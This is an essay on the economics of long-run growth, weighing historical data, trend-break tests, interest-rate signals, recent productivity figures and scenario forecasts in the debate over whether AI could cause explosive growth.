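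The population figures also have problems. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. After reviewing several other datasets, including archaeological ones, Garfinkel found very little support for a steady acceleration before the Industrial Revolution. Using Kremer's data up to 1700, he could not reject the hypothesis that population had grown at a constant percentage rate.

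The pattern depends heavily on the population estimate for the year 1. In Kremer's main series, population grew by 0.037 percent a year before that date and by 0.061 percent a year over the next 1,500 years. The two rates would be equal if the population in the year 1 were 230 million instead of 170 million. Kremer's appendix lists three other estimates, two of which are above 230 million: 300 million for the year 1 from John Durand, and 256 million for the year 14 from Colin Clark. With either of these, and the same 4 million people in 10,000 BC, growth was slower afterwards than before. The third, 133 million for the year 1 from Edward Deevey, would make the acceleration larger.

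Roodman's results hardly change when the early output figures are all much higher or all much lower. The median date for the explosion stays between 2043 and 2050. But because this test moves the early figures together, it doesn't show what would happen if only the figure for one important date were wrong. Other choices matter more. Starting a million years ago instead of 12,000 gives 2041 if the data after 1950 are ten-yearly and 2060 if they are annual. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that extrapolating from the years 500 to 1000 puts the explosion around 2100, while extrapolating from 1300 to 1950 puts it in the late twentieth century.

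Even with poor data, it is beyond reasonable doubt that population growth sped up after farming began. If population had always grown at the farming-era rate of 0.037 percent a year, the 4 million people alive in 10,000 BC would have descended from a single couple living about 39,000 years earlier. Humans had already existed for much longer than that, so hunter-gatherer populations must have grown far more slowly on average. Growth also clearly sped up after 1500. The early figures are not good enough to show whether it was speeding up between the start of farming and 1500.

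Kremer's supporters and critics also disagree about the period after 1500. A commenter on Garfinkel's post argued that because growth accelerated continuously in the only period with decent data, continuous acceleration is the more natural assumption for earlier times. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting a few centuries would look much the same. He added that the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which could happen only once, probably caused much of the Old World's population growth after 1500.

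### English productivity since 1250

England has unusually good records of wages, which allow a more direct test. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from the fact that more workers on the same land each produce less. In their simplest version,

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

where α measures how much extra workers reduce wages. They estimate it from the Black Death and later plagues, which halved the population between 1300 and 1450 while wages rose substantially. Any change in wages that population cannot account for must then come from productivity.

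By 1630 the population had recovered, and both it and the real wage were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. With better technology, the same number of workers would have earned more. Bouscasse and colleagues conclude that productivity did not grow between 1250 and 1600. It then grew by about 2 percent a decade until 1800 and by 5 percent a decade between 1810 and 1860. Even the later rate is only 0.5 percent a year, well below the 1.3 percentage points a year that productivity has contributed to US growth since the 1950s.

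England's three and a half centuries without growth look more like the period before a transition than a slow part of a continuous acceleration. But the English estimates cannot rule out the progress that Kremer's data imply between 1200 and 1500, which is slow enough to fall within their margin of error. England was also one small country, and ideas could have been accumulating elsewhere.

The results also fit poorly with a sudden Industrial Revolution. Productivity began to grow nearly two centuries before steam power spread, and the paper attributes much of the faster output growth after 1760 to land becoming less important in production. Coal and steam engines supplied energy that had previously come from fields and forests, so the fixed amount of land constrained a growing population less. The trend did break, but the change took more than 200 years, and people would have had trouble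 noticing it in any one decade.

Bouscasse and colleagues also find that population adjusted much more slowly than Kremer's simple model assumes. Doubling incomes raised population growth by only 3 to 6 percentage points a decade, and after a plague it took more than a century to make up half the loss. A country could therefore stay well above subsistence for generations before its population caught up.

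### Why the acceleration stopped

Slow adjustment helps explain how the loop between people and ideas ended. Kremer shows in a fuller version of his model that technology eventually improves faster than population can grow, because people can have only so many children. Income per person then starts to rise. Beyond some level of income, people choose smaller families, partly because time spent raising children costs them more in lost wages and partly because they want to educate each child for longer. Demographers call this shift to smaller families the demographic transition.

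Births per woman worldwide fell from 4.97 in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s, according to United Nations figures that Roodman cites. Better technology now makes people richer instead of more numerous, so it no longer produces extra inventors. Slate Star Codex's popular essay *1960* is named after the year when the world economy left its path towards infinity.

The demographic transition explains why growth in total world output stopped accelerating, but not why growth in income per person settled at 2 percent. US income per person was already growing steadily from 1870, some 90 years before world population growth peaked, and the number of researchers kept rising quickly long after that peak. Roodman points out that US population growth fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s with no matching change in the growth of income per person.

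If a shortage of new people stopped the acceleration, machines that do the work of people could restart it. The feedback loop between output and machine researchers does not depend on birth rates, as the old loop did, and it could run much faster. World population never grew by much more than 2 percent a year, while the stock of AI chips was doubling about every ten months in early 2026.

Such a loop accelerates under the same condition as before. The returns to research, λ/(1 − φ), and the share of income going to inputs that people can increase by producing more must add up to more than 1. In Kremer's model, people are such an input. If land takes a third of income, their share is 0.67, and adding the modern estimate of 0.32 for the returns to research gives 0.99. On these numbers the historical loop would not quite have accelerated, which fits Garfinkel's finding that Kremer's model may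 stop predicting an explosion when one of its key parameters is estimated from recent data. If land took only a tenth of income, as it might once capital is included, the total would be 1.22 and growth would accelerate.

In a fully automated economy the total would be about 1.27. The model therefore supports a future acceleration more strongly than it supports the claim that the same mechanism caused the past one. A future acceleration would still require machines to do nearly all work, including research.

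Garfinkel also doubts that new ideas drove most growth before modern times. Farmers cleared land, acquired draught animals and spread existing crops to new places. To the extent that this explains early growth, history offers less support for a restart through machine researchers. The argument from the models would be unaffected, since it doesn't depend on how early growth happened.

### Estimating from very few changes

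The safest count is two large accelerations in 12,000 years, one with farming and one with industry. A third change, in the other direction, came around 1960, when growth stopped accelerating. These changes show that growth rates can change, which forecasters who look only at data since 1870 would miss. They don't show how often such changes happen, because the answer depends on how one measures time.

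Two accelerations in 12,000 years suggest about a 1 percent chance of another by 2100. Hanson counts doublings of world output instead of years. The hunting and farming eras each lasted eight or nine doublings, and if output grows by 3 percent a year, it will double about three more times by 2100, which suggests a chance of around 30 percent. Counting doublings makes more sense if new eras depend on the size of the economy or the number of people looking for ideas, while counting years is better if they depend on accidents. Two cases are too few to show which is right.

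Knowing whether past growth accelerated in jumps or continuously would help forecasters less than the length of the debate suggests. Replying to Garfinkel's post, Roodman accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and put significant weight on those episodes being over. But he noted that if each of Hanson's eras gives way to a faster one, that view also predicts a singularity. Garfinkel finds a one-off transition at least as plausible as a long acceleration, but still thinks the right attitude to growth before modern times is significant ignorance. That ignorance is compatible with either a 30 percent or a 1 percent chance of a sudden break in growth, so choosing between them requires evidence about whether machines can replace people as the source of new ideas.

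## Why economists distrust forecasts that break the trend

Many economists doubt a forecast of 10 or 30 percent growth before they have looked at the model behind it. Their reasons come down to three claims:

1. The 2 percent trend survived electricity, computers, two world wars and the Great Depression, so it will probably survive AI.
2. A model that fits what has happened deserves more trust than one that predicts something nobody has observed.
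3. If a break were coming, there would already be signs of it.

All three count against forecasts of stagnation too, though most of the debate is about explosive growth.

### A forecast from 1929

Charles Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, imagines an economist in 1929 who fits a straight line to the logarithm of US GDP per person since 1880 and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 percent too high. Growth averaged 1.81 percent a year before 1929 and 1.75 percent afterwards, despite the Depression, the Second World War and the inventions of those decades.

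Jones's formal tests also found no significant change in the growth rate. He looked for a gradual rise or fall, tried every year from 1896 to 1970 as the possible date of a lasting shift, and compared 1880–1929 with 1950–87.

Jones argued that this steadiness contradicted the growth models of the time, including Romer's, in which a permanent rise in investment or research permanently raises growth. The number of researchers, investment, schooling and trade had all risen in many rich countries since the war, but growth had not. Either the effects had cancelled out by an astonishing coincidence or the models were wrong. Jones estimated that a permanent rise in investment lifts growth for only eight to ten years. Economists saw Romer's theory of faster growth fail against the data when it was only five years old, which probably helps to explain their caution now.

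Jones makes a similar point about computers in his 2026 paper. The owner of a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had in the 1970s. That is growth of about 45 percent a year for 50 years, while US income per person rose less than threefold. A post on Conversable Economist asks whether anyone in 1970 who knew how cheap computing would become would have predicted another half-century of 2 percent growth.

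The statistical evidence is weaker than the 1929 story suggests. Jones's estimate of the change in growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–87 has a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.69 to +1.88 percentage points. Annual growth varies so much that the comparison cannot rule out a doubling of the growth rate.

The near-perfect forecast also depends on the data and the end date. In the later data Jones used in 2015, growth was faster after 1929 than before, and an economist who extended the pre-1929 average would have underestimated 2007 income by about 30 percent. *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas* (Jones 2002) describes the constant trend as only an approximation.

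Even 150 years of perfectly steady growth would not show that breaks are very rare. If a lasting break had a 1 percent chance of occurring each year, the highest rate Philippon suggests, there would still be a 22 percent chance of seeing none in that time.

### Most other rich countries did have breaks

Ben-David and Papell (1994), in *The Great Wars, the Great Crash, and the Unit Root Hypothesis*, looked for breaks in 16 rich countries, using annual GDP figures that mostly began in 1860 or 1870 and ended in 1989. They tested each year in turn as the date of a break and kept the one that gave the strongest evidence for steady growth on either side of it. The break could change the level of output, its growth rate or both.

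In nearly every country the chosen date fell in a world war or around the start of the Depression. Output dropped sharply and then recovered, as the Solow model predicts. But in most countries growth did not go back to its old rate after the recovery. The table gives growth in GDP per person, in percent a year, for six of them:

| Country | Year of break | Before the break | After recovery, to 1989 |
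|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 1944 | 1.9 | 5.6 |
| France | 1939 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| Sweden | 1916 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Britain | 1918 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| United States | 1929 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| Canada | 1928 | 2.4 | 2.3 |

"Recovery" here means that income had caught up with the path it would have followed without the break. In the countries that recovered, later growth averaged 2.3 times the old rate. Only the United States and Canada closely followed the standard story of a return to the old path.

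Twenty years later, *Long run time series tests of constant steady-state growth* (Papell and Prodan, 2014) reached a similar result with more than 139 years of data. Papell and Prodan found a constant trend in the United States and Canada, and lasting changes in the level of income but not its growth rate in three other rich countries. In seven rich countries and four Asian ones, they found lasting changes in the growth rate. They report that recovery from the shocks does not explain these results.

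These studies refute the idea that growth always returns to its old rate. They are less helpful on whether growth at the frontier can speed up. Japan and France were far behind the United States in 1950 and could grow quickly by adopting American methods, a process that takes much longer than rebuilding after a war. Charles Jones found that growth in Austria, France, Germany, Italy and Japan gradually fell between 1950 and 1988, as we would expect if these countries were running out of things to copy.

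The claim that the trend has survived everything therefore rests on evidence from the United States and its closest neighbour. Forecasters have good reason to concentrate on the leading economy, but doing so leaves them with roughly one history to learn from.

### Why the trend survived

The trend may have lasted because of the great inventions. If each new general purpose technology replaced a fading one, as Jones has suggested, AI could be the next in the series, and growth would stay near 2 percent. AI could also differ from earlier technologies in a way that changes the growth rate.

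The economist Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, debated this in *The Great Inflection?* in 2023. Besiroglu answers, as in his review with Erdil, that earlier inventions never fully replaced people, so the supply of workers and researchers still depended on births.

Clancy replies with a small model. In it, inventing new technology takes many tasks, all of them necessary. Each year machines take over 1 percent of the tasks, which frees 1 percent more people for the rest. But new ideas are getting harder to find, so each task takes 1 percent more hours every year. The two changes cancel, and technology improves at a constant rate. Automation can go on like this for a century, replacing dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations for a living, without growth speeding up.

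Clancy also notes that rising wages have always given firms a reason to automate whatever still needed people. Firms responded by spending more on research, but growth did not rise. Besiroglu thinks AI will be different because each older machine took over only a small part of production and required expensive changes to everything around it. A general AI system could take over many tasks at once, and firms could expand its computing power by spending more.

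The two largely agree about what an acceleration would require. In Clancy's model, growth becomes explosive if automation gets much faster or if machines eventually do every task, and nobody has observed either. The historical record is therefore good evidence against expecting an acceleration just because AI is as important as electricity, but weak evidence about a technology that could replace people in all their work, since no earlier technology did.

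### Trusting models beyond the data

Even if such a technology arrived, Clancy would hesitate to believe the models. All models leave things out, and economists choose simplifications that do little harm under the conditions they study. Ten years of 20 percent growth would fit about 90 years of ordinary progress into a decade, and an omission that never mattered before might matter then. Clancy lists many possible examples, including the time crops take to grow, approval procedures for new drugs, and work that only cancels out other people's work, such as rival advertising campaigns.

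Clancy put the chance of explosive growth at 10 to 20 percent and Besiroglu at 65 percent, both on the condition that AI becomes able to do most or all human tasks. They used "explosive" to mean at least ten times the growth rate of the past century, lasting a decade or more.

Benjamin Jones, who wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* with Aghion and Charles Jones, is also sceptical. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, his review of Davidson's 2021 study, he objects to one way of arguing from history. Davidson had pointed out that growth once rose tenfold, from 0.3 to 3 percent a year, so another tenfold rise to 30 percent has a precedent. But if early growth was really 0.03 percent, the rise was a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case, growth rose by about 3 percentage points. History therefore provides a precedent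 for a rise of 3 points, but not for anything close to 30.

Benjamin Jones then says that 30 percent annual growth would make people about 1,000 times as rich after 25 years (the exact figure is closer to 700). Average US income today is only about 100 times what a person needs to avoid starving. Such growth would require replacing most equipment and infrastructure every few years, as if the world went from horses to aeroplanes and immediately to something far better. Owners of the old equipment and workers with the old skills would try to stop it.

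Davidson replied by imagining two economists in 1600. One says growth has already risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, so 3 percent is possible. The other says growth has never risen by more than 0.3 points, and that an economy doubling every 25 years is absurd. The first economist was right. Davidson also suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of world output, so that no one can get a huge ratio by choosing a rate near zero.

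The example is a good answer to people who dismiss 30 percent growth because it sounds crazy, but it benefits from hindsight. An economist who made the tenfold argument about the frontier in 1900 would have been wrong for more than a century so far.

They disagreed less about how long explosive growth might last. Davidson pointed out that average world income was about $10,000 a year, while some people already consumed over $1 million a year. Raising everyone to that level would mean a hundredfold increase, or about 18 years of 30 percent growth, and would not need many new inventions. Benjamin Jones answered that this is catch-up growth, which depends on property rights, corruption and conflict as well as technology. But he found a limited period of 30 percent growth, such as a decade, more plausible than a century of it, which would multiply income about 250 billion times.

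### Several models fit the same past

The rule of trusting whichever model fits the data is hard to apply, because models that fit the past about equally well give different predictions about the future. For example, Benjamin Jones calculated that income would rise by 50 percent if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, while Davidson calculated that it would rise fourfold. The weak-links formula given earlier reproduces Jones's answer if the elasticity of substitution is about 0.37, and Davidson's if it is two-thirds. Both values lie within the range that economists usually estimate for the elasticity between capital and labour.

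The robot model described earlier is a more extreme case. It gives the same figures as the Solow model for 115 years, then departs from the Kaldor facts. Trammell and Korinek find a similar departure across the models of fully automated production they review.

Charles Jones rejected models in which output is simply proportional to capital, because higher investment had not permanently raised growth. The simplest models of full automation have the same form, but his tests have little bearing on their use after full automation. He tested the models on economies where every machine still needed people, and the case for using them after full automation is that machines would no longer need people. We cannot learn from his results whether that will happen, or how fast the economy would grow if it did.

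Forecasts of steady growth also go beyond the data. Nobody has observed a frontier economy that kept growing at 2 percent after its research workforce stopped growing, and the semi-endogenous model predicts a slowdown in that case. An economist who asks others to prove that growth will change is assuming that it will stay at 2 percent if nothing else changes. But the growth of the research workforce is already changing, and AI is changing how people do research.

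Clancy's doubts about models are therefore a better argument for a wide range of forecasts than for a confident forecast of 2 percent. He expects AI to raise growth somewhat, but adds that if reasoning is too weak to predict a transformed economy, a machine that supplies more reasoning may also achieve less than its makers hope. This is a fair point about reasoning alone, but AI systems that can run experiments and learn from the results would have more evidence to work with than economists do.

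### Looking for early signs

The remaining claim is that there would be signs of a break in advance. William Nordhaus did the most careful test of this claim. He defined a singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year, worked out what should happen as an economy approaches it, and compared these predictions with US data up to about 2014.

| Expected sign | US data | Present? |
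|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards industries with fast productivity growth | No such shift | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | 1.3% a year on average since 1949, drifting slightly down | No |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Yes |
| Capital goods get cheaper relative to wages at a rising rate | 1.4% a year in 1960–90, 0.5% in 2000–12 | No |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Capital grew 0.2% a year more slowly in 2000–12 | No |
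| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | 4.6% in 1960, 9.1% in 1990, 10.1% in 2012 | Yes |
| Wages rise faster | 1.8% a year in 1960–90, 1.1% in 2000–13 | No |

Information capital here means information-processing equipment together with software, research and other intellectual property.

Five of the seven signs were absent. For the other two, Nordhaus extended the trends to see when growth might take off. In his simulations, growth passes 20 percent when capital receives about 80 percent of income. If capital's share kept rising at its pace since 2000, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Extending the trend in information capital gave a date more than a century away.

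Nordhaus hoped economists would keep a running scoreboard of this kind, and the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* uses a later version of his list. At least one of the two positive signs has become stronger since 2014, because labour's share of nonfarm business output is at a record low, which puts capital's share at a record high. Productivity growth has also picked up, but only to about its long-run average.

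These tests are most useful for ruling out the gradual process Nordhaus had in mind. According to Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, his simulation assumes a constant workforce, information capital that improves by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 between that capital and labour. Capital then slowly takes over the economy, and the signs build up for decades before growth becomes extreme. In the robot model, all seven signs would be absent for the 115 years before firms bought their first robot. If robots were getting cheaper quickly, labour's share would then fall only a decade or so before growth became much faster.

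The tests also can't show how soon AI will be able to do more. Straight-line projections of capital's share up to 2014 contain no information about systems built ten years later.

### What interest rates imply

Investors might anticipate a break in growth before it affects output. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose looking for investors' expectations in long-term real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation). People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today and more reason to borrow, which pushes real rates up. People who expect AI to kill everyone also have less reason to save, so that expectation should raise rates as well.

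The first effect follows from the theory of saving described earlier. Rearranging its equation shows that the real interest rate equals impatience plus η times the growth of consumption, where η measures how strongly people prefer steady consumption. The three economists consider interest rates a better guide than share prices. Explosive growth would raise both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so shares could go up or down.

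*AGI and the EMH* (2023) argues that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low, so either investors did not expect transformative AI in that time or they were making a huge mistake.

To support the theory, Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, which show real interest rates directly. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 or 20 years. Surveys of forecasters covering 89 countries gave similar results. The bond evidence is thin, as they partly acknowledge, because the longest series begins in 1985 and so contains fewer than two separate 20-year periods. None of these countries has ever grown at close to 30 percent a year. Using the results to detect expectations of explosive growth therefore means trusting a model far outside the range of its data, which is also what sceptics object to in the growth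 models.

Low interest rates are also weak evidence against a modest chance of explosive growth. Suppose investors expect growth of 2 percent a year for the next 20 years, followed by a possible jump to 30 percent a year for ten years. With η equal to 1, certainty about the jump would raise the 30-year real interest rate by about 8 percentage points, a 50 percent chance would raise it by about 2 points, and a 10 percent chance by only 0.3. The effect of a small chance is limited because a bond's price depends mainly on the future in which its owner would need the money. If growth does jump, everyone is rich and the payment hardly matters. A 10 percent chance of extinction within 30 years would raise the rate by about the same amount, 0.35 points.

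Low long-term rates are strong evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth. They are only weak evidence that investors thought the chance was below 10 percent, because government borrowing or central bank policy can easily move real rates by 0.3 points.

Other effects could also hide the signal. If AI makes the future more uncertain, people may save more as a precaution, which lowers rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms. If it brings new products, such as a treatment for ageing, people might save to afford them. Chow and colleagues considered versions of the theory with new goods and still expect growth to raise rates.

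An abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) describes a more direct test, which measured US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. In the simple theory, this means that investors came to expect less growth, a lower risk of extinction or both. They may have expected more from each release than they got. Other news during those weeks may also have affected yields.

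In March 2026, Halperin was still explaining why interest rates did not reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

Companies' spending is a more optimistic sign. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five largest US technology firms invested $380 billion in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 were about twice that. They warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless profits grow to match. But that doesn't require explosive economic growth. If equipment lasts five years and investors want a return of 10 percent, spending $760 billion a year eventually requires about $1 trillion a year in extra profit before depreciation, roughly 3 percent of US GDP. Even if all of that were new output, reaching it over five years would add only about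 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, not counting any gains to the firms' customers.

### Productivity up to late 2026

A single quarter of productivity data is weak evidence of a change in trend, because the figures can be revised substantially within weeks. In the most recent data, the Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that output per hour in US nonfarm business grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Weeks later it revised the figure to 4.9 percent, the fastest rate since the third quarter of 2020.

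Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.4 percent. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent between 2007 and 2019 and 2.2 percent since 1947. Productivity growth has therefore returned to about its postwar average after a slow period. In manufacturing it has been only 0.3 percent a year since 2019.

Economists disagree about how much of the recovery AI explains. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of the forecasting firm Capital Economics points to information and communication industries, where output rose while employment fell, and concludes that AI is making a large contribution. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* offers a more ordinary explanation. Through 2025, labour input grew about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than in 2013–19, while output grew at much the same pace. Firms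 could produce this pattern without any new technology if they had kept too many workers through a downturn and then cut hours.

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Jason Furman (2026) writes mainly about AI's effect on spending. He believes AI has also begun to raise productivity a little, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Data centres and their equipment cost about $840 billion a year, around 2.5 percent of GDP. Using the Federal Reserve's economic model, he estimates that the building boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, because the United States imports about three-quarters of the additional investment. The effect is about 0.6 percent if it includes the rise in share prices, which encourages people to spend.

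These are changes in the level of GDP over about two years, and Furman expects most of them to reverse if the boom ends. They would make growth slightly faster for a while even if AI never made anyone more productive. Productivity data up to late 2026 therefore give little support to the claim that a break in growth has begun.

### How long a break would take to detect

The data could not yet have shown a moderate break, however. Suppose annual growth typically differs from its average by about 2 percentage points, and that the years are independent. The average of *n* years then has a standard error of 2/√*n*, which is the typical size of the error that chance alone produces. Statisticians often take a change seriously once it reaches two standard errors. A rise of *d* points reaches that size when

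*d* = 2 × 2/√*n*, so *n* = (4/*d*)²

| Lasting rise in growth | Years to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 |
| 1 point | 16 |
| 2 points | 4 |
| 5 points | less than 1 |
| 10 points | less than 1 |

This calculation understates the time needed to detect a change, because it assumes that economists know the old average exactly. Luck can still hide the change. After 16 years, a true 1-point rise has only about an even chance of having passed the threshold, and reaching an 80 percent chance takes about 32 years. Growth was also more variable in the past. The wide interval in Charles Jones's comparison implies typical swings of about 4 points, which would stretch the 16 years to 64.

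Productivity growth since 2019 has been 0.8 points higher than in the previous business cycle. If productivity varies as much as this example assumes, that difference over nearly seven years is about one standard error, so it could be a real improvement or chance.

In the slower of Jones and Tonetti's two simulations, growth rises by half a percentage point by 2075, and that rise would be almost impossible to confirm from GDP figures before it was over. Stagnation could be just as hard to detect, since a fall in growth from 2 percent to 1 percent would also take about 16 years to reach two standard errors.

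A jump in growth from 2 to 12 percent would be obvious almost at once, because growth in the first year would exceed the average by five times the usual variation. No such jump appears in the data so far. This is evidence against a future jump only if growth must pass slowly through the rates in between, and models differ on whether it must. Even a very good first year could be misleading, because an economy can rebound by several points after a deep recession, so forecasters would want a second such year or evidence that machines were doing much more of the work.

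## What a possible break means for forecasts

A jump in growth from 2 to 12 percent would be obvious within a year or two, but governments, investors and households have to plan before then. Some forecasters try to estimate how likely such a break is. Others assume the trend will continue and calculate only how far AI might lift output above it, so their results are not evidence about whether the trend will break.

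### Adding an AI gain to a baseline

Acemoglu, in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), and Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, estimated how much AI will add to TFP over ten years. They used the same formula:

TFP gain = exposed share × profitable share × cost saving × labour share

The exposed share is the part of GDP that comes from tasks AI could affect. The profitable share is the part of those tasks that firms will find worth automating within the decade. AI saves a fraction of the labour cost of each automated task, and labour makes up a little over half of the task's total cost. The two sets of inputs below come from the MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, an online calculator that lets readers try their own values.

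| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Cost saving | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10 |

In Acemoglu's version, firms automate tasks worth 4.6 percent of GDP and the cost of those tasks falls by 14 percent, so the whole economy becomes 0.66 percent more productive. That adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth, compared with 0.68 points in Aghion and Bunel's version. Both versions assume the economy works the same way, but Aghion and Bunel chose a higher value for every input, and those differences multiply to produce the tenfold gap.

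The formula is a version of Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one activity raises total productivity by the saving times that activity's share of the economy. It is unreliable for large changes. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) extrapolates the effect of better AI models and estimates a productivity gain of about 20 percent over ten years. It multiplies an exposed share of 19.9 percent by a productivity effect of 175 percent and a labour share of 57 percent. But the formula requires a cost saving, and a cost cannot fall by 175 percent. A worker who gets 2.75 times as much done costs 64 percent less per task, and with that figure the formula gives about 7 percent. The calculation also leaves out the profitable share.

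If AI could do every task, firms found all of them worth automating, and the labour cost fell to zero, the formula would give a TFP gain of 57 percent, based on a labour share of 57 percent. Spread over ten years, that is 4.6 percent a year, with no further gain afterwards. In the growth models described earlier, free machine labour would instead end diminishing returns to capital and could make growth explosive. The formula's form caps the total gain, so no choice of inputs can produce a lasting break.

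Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) has the same structure over a longer period. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032. Growth returns to trend once firms have finished adopting AI, apart from a lasting increase of 0.04 points as activity shifts towards faster-growing industries. GDP in 2075 is 3.7 percent higher than it would be without AI. This method is a reasonable way to estimate what a particular technology will add as firms adopt it. Using the result as a forecast of growth in 2075 also means accepting the baseline, which the calculation does not test.

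Aghion and Bunel's second method, based on past technological revolutions, gave a much larger boost of 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. But it assumes that AI will resemble technologies that did not change the long-run growth trend.

### Intervals based on past growth

Statisticians can estimate the uncertainty around a trend from how much growth has varied. The economists Ulrich Müller, James Stock and Mark Watson did this for 113 countries, using GDP per person from 1900 to 2017, and projected it 100 years ahead. Even with that much data, their forecast intervals for the distant future are very wide.

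Forecast intervals are wider if the trend itself can drift. If yearly growth typically differs from its average by 2 points and the average never changes, good and bad years cancel out. A 90 percent interval for average growth is then about 0.7 points either side of the trend over 25 years, and only 0.3 points over 100 years. If the trend also drifts at random by about 0.1 points a year, the intervals become 0.8 points over 25 years and 1 point over 100, so forecasts get less certain with distance, as they should. Slow drift makes moderate stagnation believable, but not a sudden jump to 12 percent growth, which would still be about 20 standard deviations away over 25 years.

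Expert surveys could in principle fill this gap, because experts can consider events that have never happened. Davidson used a 2018 survey by Peter Christensen and colleagues in which experts forecast average world growth per person up to 2100. A normal distribution fitted to their answers has a mean of 2.06 percent and a standard deviation of 1.12 points. Under that distribution, the chance of average growth above 10 percent is less than one in a trillion.

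Davidson considers this the best evidence against explosive growth from people who expect the trend to continue, but gives reasons to discount it. The organisers showed the experts growth data from the twentieth century and did not ask about advanced AI. The experts rated their own expertise at about 6 out of 10. A low average can also include a short period of explosive growth. Ten years of 30 percent growth and 80 years of 2 percent growth average 4.8 percent a year, far below 10 percent.

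### Scenarios without probabilities

Korinek and colleagues, in their work for Anthropic, avoided choosing a single forecast. They wrote three scenarios for the United States up to 2030, which all start from the same estimate of AI use in mid-2026:

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
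| Productivity gain on each task | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the final year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The MIT Stone Center shows that these results are close to those from a version of Acemoglu's formula. In the extreme scenario, the formula gives a TFP gain of about 14 percent, and the full model gives 13 percent. GDP rises by much more than TFP because firms also invest heavily, leaving the capital stock 56 percent larger than it would be without AI.

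So the 15 percent growth comes mostly from very fast adoption, and growth would need another source once adoption was complete. Cognitive occupations employ about 62 percent of American workers. If AI did all of that work and the gain on each task stayed at its 2030 level, the formula would give a total TFP gain of about 30 percent, only twice the gain reached by 2030.

AI-driven research could be that source, but it contributes very little in the model. Korinek and colleagues left out advances in robotics and important feedback between research and automation, and therefore stopped at 2030. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a summary for general readers, describes the extreme scenario as probably the result of AI systems that improve themselves, although the rise in AI's abilities is an assumption in the model.

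The scenarios have no probabilities attached. Peter McCrory, an Anthropic economist and co-author, told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that part of their value is helping people plan. A government can use them to check whether unemployment insurance would cope with 12 percent unemployment, but it needs at least a rough probability to decide how much to spend on preparing for it. Korinek and colleagues did survey 10,980 American adults, and the median answers came close to the substantial scenario. But views varied widely, and about 30 percent expected AI to save no time, even on tasks suited to it.

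### The median, the mean and the unlikely case

A forecaster who thinks a break is possible can't sum up the forecast with a single growth rate. Suppose, for illustration, that over 25 years there is an 80 percent chance that growth stays at 2 percent, a 15 percent chance that it averages 4 percent, and a 5 percent chance that it averages 20 percent.

| Growth | Chance | Output after 25 years (today = 1) | Contribution to the mean |
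|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 80% | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 4% | 15% | 2.7 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 5% | 95 | 4.8 |

In the median outcome, output grows 2 percent a year and reaches 1.6 times today's level. Mean output is 6.5 times today's level, and about three-quarters of it comes from the case with a 5 percent chance. Reaching that mean would take steady growth of 7.8 percent a year, but none of the three cases has growth close to that rate.

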